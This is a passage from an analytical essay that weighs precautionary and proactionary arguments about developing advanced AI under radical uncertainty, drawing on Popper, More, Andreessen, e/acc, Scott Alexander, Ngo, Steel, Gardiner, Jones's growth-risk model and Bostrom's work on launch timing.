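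### Popper and Deutsch

In his essay, Cowen appeals to the reader's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)". Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave a classic argument for this kind of unpredictability in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could do so would know it already.
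3. So nobody can predict the course of history, insofar as it depends on new knowledge.

This argument fits AI well because AI's effects depend on future discoveries, some of which AI systems may make themselves.

Popper didn't rule out predictions about what will happen under stated conditions, such as those an economist makes from a theory of prices. People who fear AI usually make conditional predictions too. They say that if somebody builds a superintelligence whose goals nobody chose, humanity will lose control of it. Popper's argument gives us a reason to distrust any date for this event, because the date depends on future discoveries, but it doesn't show that the conditional prediction is wrong. The argument also counts against Cowen's confidence that the good will outweigh the bad. In politics, Popper favoured small reforms whose mistakes people could notice and correct, an approach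 that is hard to reconcile with taking a plunge.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls the precautionary principle blind pessimism, because its followers avoid everything they don't know to be safe. He argues that they assume the present way of life is safe, when it may have dangers that only new knowledge could reveal or remove. A society that had refused to develop telescopes and rockets, for instance, would have no defence against an asteroid.

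This is a good criticism of a general ban on unfamiliar technologies. It is a weaker criticism of delaying one technology while looking for knowledge elsewhere, including knowledge of how to make that technology safe. Deutsch is equally critical of blind optimism, by which he means acting as if one knew that nothing terrible would happen. His own optimism is the claim that people can solve their problems if they acquire the right knowledge, which does not guarantee that they will acquire it in time.

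### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher in the extropian movement, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology, had already tried to turn such ideas into a rule for governments. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, drew on a 2004 online summit of technologists and writers. His first version has seven parts. In outline, he would have governments:

- put the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions
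- judge risks by the available science and not by popular perception
- deal with known threats before hypothetical ones
- treat natural and technological risks alike
- count the opportunities lost when people abandon a technology
- restrict an activity only if serious harm is reasonably probable, and then only in proportion
- favour measures against threats that are more certain, more immediate or harder to reverse

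More believes that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, they would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. Like Cowen, he thinks standing still is not an option, and he calls stagnation neither "realistic" nor "worthy". The technology blog The Technium makes a similar point in discussing his principle, arguing that the status quo has hidden penalties when everything around it is changing fast, and that these may only become visible over time.

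This principle is hard to apply to effects that nobody can foresee. Governments would have to estimate lost opportunities, although many of the benefits of AI are opportunities nobody has thought of. They would also have to give proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. If they credit AI with unknown benefits but set aside its unknown harms as hypothetical, they will favour going ahead before they have looked at any evidence. More criticises the precautionary principle for the opposite bias, because it assumes the worst about a technology and no harm from doing without it. An even-handed government would either count both unknown benefits and unknown harms or leave both out.

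More's last rule also has conflicting implications for AI. Extinction would be a high priority because it is the least reversible harm, but a low priority because it is far from certain and may be distant. He recommends choosing the measure with the highest expected value, which requires probabilities that believers in radical unforeseeability say nobody has.

Econlib (2007) recommended More's principle and defended "blanket skepticism" about supposedly impending disasters. Someone who dismisses every such prediction will usually be right, because most predicted disasters don't happen. But if one in a hundred does, they will be wrong about the only prediction that mattered.

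How much people want to know before acting may also depend on what they stand to gain. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, compare the precautionary and proactionary principles using the example of fossil fuel production. Companies gain from higher output and don't bear the full cost of pollution, so they benefit from acting sooner and fixing problems later, while people worried about their water would prefer to wait. AI companies and the public are in a similar position, except that much of the public also uses AI.

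### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, goes much further than More. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) says he believes in "leaps into the unknown" and in "embracing variance". He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder".

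This accusation depends on a forecast, because Andreessen can know that a delay will lead to deaths only if he knows that AI would save lives. He names car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire as things AI can fix, so he does foresee these benefits. If he also counts lives that AI would save in ways nobody can imagine, he has to count the lives it might take in equally unimaginable ways. Fortune (2023) made the same objection in its response to the manifesto, asking about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end".

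The word "murder" is also misleading. A murderer intends someone's death, whereas an official who delays a medical device usually hopes to protect patients. The official may be badly mistaken, and may be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if causing deaths without intending them were murder, an AI company whose product contributed to a fatal accident would be a murderer too, and Andreessen presumably doesn't think so.

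404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man, and Fortune doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. These criticisms aren't quite fair, because *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had called for a halt to the largest training runs seven months earlier. Halting the training of general-purpose models could also delay medical uses, even if nobody intended it to.

Andreessen expects AI to take human abilities to "unimagined heights", but he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", because he thinks change happens only at the margin. He thus leaves the good outcomes open-ended while ruling out the very worst. Anyone who accepted that range would want to go ahead, however unpredictable AI was within it. But precautionists deny that anyone can rule out the worst outcomes, and his remark about marginal change does not show that they are wrong. It is also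 unclear how AI could take human abilities to unimagined heights if change is always marginal.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founding texts is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Forbes later revealed Beff Jezos to be Guillaume Verdon, who had worked as a physicist on quantum computing.

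In their notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord make a strong claim of ignorance and an even stronger forecast. They consider it "practically impossible" to control societies accurately from the top, because societies are chaotic systems that no central authority can fully observe. But they believe that thermodynamics favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations, because these capture more energy. They want people to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

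These claims can both be true. We can predict that a gas will fill its container without being able to predict the path of any one molecule. Yudkowsky and Soares reason in a similar way when they say that they can foresee extinction without foreseeing how it would happen, so the two most opposed camps in the debate both claim to know the outcome. But chemists have measured how gases behave many times, whereas nobody has observed a series of civilisations create machines more intelligent than themselves. Even if physics did favour intelligence over billions of years, we couldn't infer from that what AI will do in the next fifty years.

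Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue for variety using a theorem of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, the theorem says that

rate of increase in average fitness = variance in fitness

In an economy where half the capital belongs to firms growing at 1 percent a year and half to firms growing at 3 percent, average growth is 2 percent. As the faster firms come to make up more of the economy, the average rises, at first by 0.01 percentage points a year. If half the capital were shrinking by 2 percent and half growing by 6 percent, the average would again start at 2 percent but rise 16 times as fast. Because average growth rises faster when firms differ more, Beff Jezos and bayeslord oppose rules that make everyone do things the same way.

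The theorem assumes that bad variants disappear while the others grow. If one firm's failure could bring down the whole economy, more variety would also mean more chances of total collapse. Biological fitness also measures success in reproducing, not whether life is good. Beff Jezos and bayeslord accept this more readily than most accelerationists would. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence and life, so a future in which machines replaced people might count as success for them. But Andreessen insists that the combination of technology and markets serves people, so two accelerationists could agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether they want it.

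### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the best-known reply to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore "it'll be fine". He thinks people had made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive. They said nobody could know, acted as if it must be far away, and were surprised by how soon it came.

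Alexander says he can't tell what the strong version of Cowen's argument is, so he considers three possibilities. To test them, he imagines that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but almost everyone would worry.

On one reading, Cowen is relying on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, wiping it out each time. The risk from AI looks like nearly 0 percent on the first comparison and nearly 100 percent on the second. A set of similar cases is called a reference class, and some people call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

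Both comparisons are weaker than they look. A clean record across only a hundred inventions is still compatible with a 1 or 2 percent risk from each. In human evolution, some earlier species may have gradually evolved into later ones rather than being wiped out. Which comparison is better depends on why each group of cases turned out as it did. No past invention could pursue its own goals, and earlier species did not design and train their successors. Both differences concern how AI works, and Cowen thinks arguing about such details is a distraction.

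Cowen may instead be counting scenarios. If AI might do a hundred things, and killing everyone is only one of them, its probability might seem to be 1 percent. Alexander objects that this makes the danger smaller whenever somebody thinks up another harmless scenario. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion. If a list has nine harmless endings and one in which they kill everyone, and we treat each as equally likely, the deadly ending has a probability of 10 percent. Splitting that ending into nine different ways of killing everyone raises the probability that we die to 50 percent, though we have learned nothing about the aliens.

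Cowen is right that any specific scenario is unlikely, but we can infer little from that about broad outcomes. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times, the chance of any particular sequence is less than one in a trillion trillion. Yet the chance of getting between 30 and 70 heads is above 99.9 percent, because a huge number of sequences fall in that range. Extinction is also a broad outcome that could come about in many ways. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks that once AI is far more capable than people, most possible futures are bad for us. But he is also counting scenarios, so he too needs to explain why the actual future should resemble most of the possible ones.

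Finally, Alexander considers whether people should treat a danger as having no chance of happening until somebody proves it. He compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus spread between people. There was also no evidence that it didn't, because nobody had studied the question yet.

### What Alexander leaves unanswered

Alexander quotes Cowen at length but leaves out the passage about stasis. The omission matters because Cowen argues that people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they develop AI, and that only AI offers a large reward. He isn't simply inferring that AI will be fine. A fair starship comparison would have to add that the world is about to become dangerous with or without the ship, and that the ship may be carrying cures for many diseases. It would then be much less clear that people should try to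 turn it away.

Alexander comes closest to answering Cowen at the end. Cowen writes that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could take such plunges. Alexander jokes that they designed one that excels at blocking innovation, and that AI is the one problem its obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. If he is right that American society is so good at blocking innovation, the United States could slow AI down, and going ahead is a choice. This doesn't settle what other countries would do or whether waiting is itself dangerous. The plane example answers Cowen more directly, because Mowshowitz accepts that stasis is over and still sees a reason to delay.

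### Why total uncertainty doesn't mean 50 percent

Alexander also proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. Anyone who gives a different figure must have a reason other than uncertainty. Philosophers use the name "principle of indifference" for the general idea that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely if they have no reason to favour any of them.

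But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. AI could kill everyone, leave people alive but worse off, or leave them at least as well off as before. Only one of these can happen, but a person who was totally uncertain about each and followed Alexander's rule would give each 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. If the person gives them equal shares instead, extinction gets 33 percent. Dividing the good outcome into "slightly better off" and "much better off" reduces extinction's share to 25 percent.

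Measurements lead to the same problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long, and we know nothing else about their size. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have edges shorter than 1 centimetre. But each face has an area of up to 4 square centimetres, and if every area is equally likely, only a quarter of the cubes are that small. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth are. Since we know nothing else about the cubes, we have no reason to choose one of these answers over the others.

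Alexander could answer that his rule is only for statements like the one about bloxors, where we don't know what the words mean. That seems right, but then the rule doesn't apply to AI, because we know what extinction is and that it is one of several possible outcomes. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause it at 33 percent and says he has thought about the question a great deal. His estimate therefore depends on his reasons, just as Cowen's "distant possibility" depends on Cowen's. Alexander's complaint that Cowen hasn't given a figure is still fair, since "distant" could mean 1 percent or 10 percent, and the difference could matter for policy.

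### Why the two sides talk past each other

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how people state probabilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, distinguishes two conventions. Under inside view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust the figure for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance of it at 20 percent, because the subject is so unfamiliar.

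Ngo describes a typical failed conversation. One person says there is a 90 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe, and the other asks how anyone can be so sure about something unprecedented. The first answers that they see hardly any plausible ways to survive, the other replies that nobody can forecast the future that well, and both get frustrated. They argue about whether such confidence is possible and never discuss the first person's model of what AI will do. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky. He would prefer the first person to leave out the number and start with how few plausible ways to survive they can see. The other can then examine the reasons, however much they think the forecast should be adjusted for unpredictability.

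He defends the adjustment by pointing out that people often ask the wrong question. Someone wondering two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would have compared it with the other sciences they knew or could imagine. They would probably never have thought of computer science.

The adjustment can be written as a formula. Let *m* be the probability of catastrophe according to a person's model, *k* the chance that the model is badly flawed, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then

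(1 − *k*)*m* + *kr*

Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, but there is a 50 percent chance that the model is badly flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent when the model is flawed, the overall chance is 50 percent; if it is 70 percent, the overall chance is 80 percent. So doubts about a pessimistic model are reassuring only to the extent that there is some other reason to expect a good outcome, as one of Ngo's readers pointed out in a comment. Cowen finds such a reason in the history of technology, but Mowshowitz thinks that history is a poor guide to something more intelligent than we are.

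They would therefore still disagree even if they stated probabilities in the same way. Another reader of Ngo's post made this point about Cowen, suggesting that he and Yudkowsky really disagree about whether we should reason about AI as we do about other technologies.

The formula also shows how much Cowen must doubt the pessimist's model to make the risk small. Suppose he thinks there is no danger if the model is badly flawed, so *r* is zero. If he is 90 percent sure that it is badly flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still 9 percent. To bring that chance below 1 percent, he has to be almost 99 percent sure. Someone that confident is no longer agnostic about the model and should be able to say what is wrong with it.

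The pessimist can't win by stating a high number either, because anyone can invent a model that gives 90 percent. Ngo suggests judging how much to trust a model by the kind of evidence behind it, such as how long the person who holds it has thought about the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. By that standard, a long record of correct predictions about how AI systems behave should count for much more than a persuasive story about how the world will end or how AI will save it.

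## Do unknown benefits offset an unknown chance of ruin?

If nobody can foresee what AI will do, it could turn out far better or far worse than anyone expects. Precautionists therefore have to explain why the possibility of very bad outcomes should determine whether to restrain AI when, as in Taleb's argument, ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions.

### Payoffs that gain or lose from uncertainty

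Suppose a bet pays +*s* or −*s* with equal chance. The average payoff is zero for every *s*, so someone who cares only about averages doesn't mind how uncertain the bet is. A limit on losses or gains changes this. If losses stop at 1, perhaps because players can't lose more than their stake, the average is (*s* − 1)/2, which rises from 0 to 4.5 as *s* goes from 1 to 10. If gains stop at 1 but losses have no limit, the average is (1 − *s*)/2, which falls from 0 to −4.5 over the same range.

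A payoff is convex if wider uncertainty raises its average, and concave if wider uncertainty lowers it. Taleb's book *Antifragile* (2012) is largely about finding convex payoffs. He recommends trial and error in which each failure does little harm and a rare success brings an enormous gain. He opposes genetically modified crops, which is consistent with this advice because he welcomes uncertainty only where losses have a limit.

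An investor in AI companies has a convex payoff, since the most he can lose is the money he put in. This may help explain why a venture capitalist like Andreessen believes in "embracing variance". Other people have no such protection if an AI system harms them, so their payoff may be concave.

But extinction also limits the loss, because humanity can't lose more than everything it has. If the benefits had no limit, AI might be convex for humanity as well. To find out, we would have to compare what extinction would take away with what AI could add, and people with different values will measure both differently.

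### Why good outcomes do not cancel ruin

Two hypothetical technologies each carry a 10 percent chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, one makes people comfortable and the other makes them extremely rich. The chance of survival is 90 percent either way, and the extra wealth helps no one if humanity goes extinct.

The upper tail of possible benefits is therefore irrelevant to someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of surviving, but few people want only that. Anyone who would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer gives some weight to the benefits.

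Accelerationists can also answer that some of the good outcomes help people survive. AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and going without it might mean mass death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Andreessen uses the same reasoning when he charges that delay kills people.

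About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. If AI would end deaths from all other causes as soon as it arrived, a two-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point would lead to more expected deaths among people alive today than it prevented. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those other deaths, a delay that reduced the risk by the same amount could last about 13 years before it led to more deaths than it prevented.

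Taleb and his co-authors would not count these deaths as ruin, however many there were, because other people are born and humanity survives. That is a reason to treat extinction differently from ordinary deaths, but only for someone who cares about humanity's future as well as the people now alive.

### Manson's objection and Steel's reply

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a more general difficulty in 2002. He considered a "catastrophe principle", which says that the mere possibility of an activity leading to catastrophe is enough to justify preventing it. Manson objected that it is always possible that the preventive measure will lead to catastrophe too. Unlike most of Sunstein's examples, this objection involves possible ruin on both sides, so Taleb and his co-authors can't answer it by limiting their principle to ruin.

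A halt to AI could conceivably end in catastrophe. Countries that agreed to one might have to threaten those that cheated, and the threats might lead to nuclear war. Bostrom also worries that the control apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule something out, the principle forbids both AI and the halt.

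One repair is to require more than a mere possibility of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for the catastrophe. This rules out scenarios such as jealous gods and alien invasions. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that no fixed standard of evidence solves the problem when the precaution's own dangers also meet that standard. We understand how a nuclear war could start at least as well as we understand how people could lose control of an AI.

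Steel, a philosopher of science, thinks the answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. In his example, nobody could use the principle to justify the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 if no version of it could consistently recommend the invasion.

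Steel is writing about environmental policy, but the consistency test also works for AI. Suppose we adopt a rule against anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe, and superintelligence has one. A worldwide ban backed by the threat of air strikes would fail the test, because it could plausibly lead to a catastrophic war between nuclear powers. A licensing scheme for the largest training runs would probably pass. Accelerationists would also fail the test if they used this rule to recommend superintelligence as a precaution against pandemics, because the rule forbids superintelligence too.

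This is a good reply to the charge that precaution always contradicts itself, but it doesn't settle how much evidence of harm a rule should require, which Steel leaves adjustable. If a rule requires very little evidence, it would prohibit almost every precaution along with AI. If it requires a great deal, it might allow a ban on AI, but the danger from AI might not be well enough established to call for one. Steel adds that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction, so he would reject a standard that nobody could meet until it was too late. But people would still need to agree on how plausible the various catastrophes are.

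### When only the worst case should count

One of the rules Stirling mentioned, which decision theorists call "maximin", picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates why this is a poor rule for general use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5, even if there is a 99 percent chance that the first would yield 7 and the second 15.

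In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases where maximin makes sense. He drew on the work of John Rawls, a political philosopher. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions are that:

- people have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin can guarantee
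- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Homeowners give up a little money they won't miss much so that a fire can't bankrupt them.

Precautionists can use his conditions to explain why the worst possible outcomes should decide the matter, rather than the best. If people already have enough, they don't need the best outcomes and can concentrate on avoiding the worst. Radical unforeseeability would satisfy the condition about probabilities, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. Whether the threat is realistic depends on the arguments about superintelligence.

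The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may not care much about becoming ten times richer. But someone with an incurable cancer has no acceptable minimum to protect, and AI might be the only thing that could save them. Maximin also requires the cautious choice to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and giving up AI does not do so, because a nuclear war could still happen.

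Aldred, whom the encyclopedia cites, instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, however much people want it. Extinction might well be one of them. But then even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh a cure for every disease, unless we dismissed the threat as unrealistic. We would have to rely on a threshold for realism where an ordinary cost-benefit analysis relies on probabilities.

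Precautionists can strengthen their case by asking society to give up only superintelligence and keep developing narrower AI for medicine. The safe minimum would then include many new treatments, so gains above it would matter less, though how much less depends on what narrow AI can achieve.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and reliably prevents a catastrophe, it is also justified under many other rules, so we can't use these easy cases to decide which rule to follow in hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation to dispute Gardiner's claim to have captured what people mean by precaution.

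*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a focus on bad outcomes and argues that risk avoidance justifies it better than a dislike of unknown odds does. In an example of Bostrom's, a coin toss doubles a person's remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Few people would accept the toss, even though they know the odds exactly and it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. If risk avoidance is why extinction deserves extra weight, extinction would deserve that weight even if we knew the odds for AI as exactly as we know them for a coin.

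### Jones's model of growth and extinction

How much the gains above a safe minimum matter is partly a question for economists. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can use advanced AI for *T* years. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. Consumption per person, which starts at *c*₀, ends up at *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of survival is e^(−*δT*). Society chooses *T* to maximise

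e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being that a person gets in a year from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero. If using AI is worthwhile at all, society should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is currently about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as *δv* is less than *g*. As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose by dying, and eventually more growth is no longer worth the danger.

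The speed at which *v* rises depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for well-being:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* if *γ* = 1

If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being can never exceed *ū*.

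Jones supposes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year. If the annual extinction risk is 1 percent and *γ* is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If *γ* is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society shouldn't use AI at all, because 2 percent times 6 is 12 percent, which is more than the 10 percent growth.

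Jones says that he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures, so uncertainty about the danger could mean the difference between choosing 40 years of AI and choosing none. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely should choose about seven and a half years if *γ* is 1, and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should choose about 11 months and accept a 1.4 percent chance. They can still calculate a best choice despite the uncertainty, but in this example it is much closer to no AI than to 40 years of it.

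In a richer model, Jones assumes that AI carries a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts it. The highest risk worth taking is

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI)

where *U* is the total well-being of everyone over time, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent, or consumption becomes infinite at once, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

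| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to well-being. Jones's figures put current well-being at 6 and its upper limit at 7, so unlimited riches would add only a sixth, and ordinary growth would provide some of that anyway. The gains are capped, as in the bet whose gains stop at 1. If an accelerationist promises an unimaginably rich future, most people may not value it much more than ordinary prosperity.

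Longer life doesn't run into this limit, because the years of life AI would add can be compared directly with the years extinction would take away. Halving the death rate therefore raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent, far more than infinite consumption does, so the best accelerationist case rests on medicine.

Giving more weight to the future strengthens both effects. For a society with *γ* at 2 that expects infinite consumption, Jones finds that lower discounting cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't reduce deaths, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if it does. The 91.2 percent figure depends on his assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine could halve deaths a century later than AI would, refusing AI would shorten lives for only that century, and the acceptable risk would be much lower.

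Jones also leaves out safety research and acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on the best length of pause, and the corrected results favour pausing in some cases where the original results did not.

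### Bostrom's two answers about delay

Bostrom has written about delay twice, more than twenty years apart. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

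Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore waste only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

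In 2026 he considered only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

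(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If it would extend remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Here the losses are capped at 40 years and the gains reach more than a thousand, so the payoff is strongly convex. In the 2003 paper, extinction destroys an immense future and speed adds almost nothing to it, so the payoff is concave. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, so he hadn't simply changed his mind.

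The 97 percent limit compares launching at once with never launching. In a more realistic model, safety research reduces the risk while people wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once that risk is down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

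With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and safety work that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait a little over nine years. If it starts at 10 percent, they should launch immediately. Discounting future years by 3 percent lowers the threshold only to 15 percent.

Someone who wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival would choose very differently. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Waiting another year improves the chance of survival as long as that year's safety work reduces the risk at launch by more than the other dangers add. If those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, and AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 22 years. That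 would cut the total chance of extinction from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but on Bostrom's figures, 43 percent of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

So people can agree on every fact about AI in this example and still disagree about whether to launch it now or in 22 years. They disagree about how to weigh the lives of existing people against the survival of humanity.

Existing people have conflicting interests too. Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 11 percent for someone who expects to live another 70 years and about 48 percent for someone who expects only ten more. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if it goes badly and less time to wait.

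His argument also depends on a forecast about medicine. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a 1 percent chance of letting people live 1,400 years, and they would otherwise live 40 as before. Life expectancy after success would be 53.6 years, and launching would still be worthwhile at any risk below 25 percent. Almost all the benefit would come from an unlikely outcome that nobody knows how to bring about. This is the Pascalian problem in reverse, with a huge reward in place of a huge loss, and precautionists can object to it on the same grounds.

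People who refuse the coin toss would not accept a 25 percent risk on those terms. Bostrom allows for their reluctance in later versions of his model by giving extra years less value as life gets longer. He finds that this lengthens the best delay, but not radically. But like Jones, he treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify more caution.

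In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he says in a note at the start of the online version that it leaves out important factors. He tentatively advises moving quickly until developers can build a highly capable AI, then pausing before fully deploying it. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after that point, because researchers could then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

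For someone who cares about both existing people and future generations, averaging the two views might not balance them, because the future could contain so many people that it would decide the result even with a very small weight. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reply suggests a "moral parliament", in which each ethical view has a limited share of the votes. Members who cared about existing people and members who cared about humanity's survival could both vote for a short pause before deployment if safety work progressed quickly during it. They would disagree about whether to rush to that stage, and about how many deaths from old age to accept for each further reduction in the risk.

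## Is a mistaken rule or a mistaken deployment harder to undo?

Uncertainty is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to correct. A short pause like the one Bostrom suggests does little harm if people can end it, and releasing a model as an experiment is reasonable if somebody can take it back. Thierer prefers lawsuits and product recalls to rules written in advance, which makes sense only if companies can correct a bad release. Hayek feared that each intervention makes the next one seem necessary, so mistaken rules pile up. Precautionists tend to think that governments can repeal a bad law but that nobody can recall a dangerous AI.

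### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out this idea for wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers land that people could develop but never restore. If they preserve it for now, they can still develop it later, after learning whether it is worth more as wilderness. When people will know more later, preserving the land therefore has an extra value, which an analysis based only on today's average estimates leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

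Economists call this extra worth option value or, more strictly, quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes should give up something to keep a choice open.

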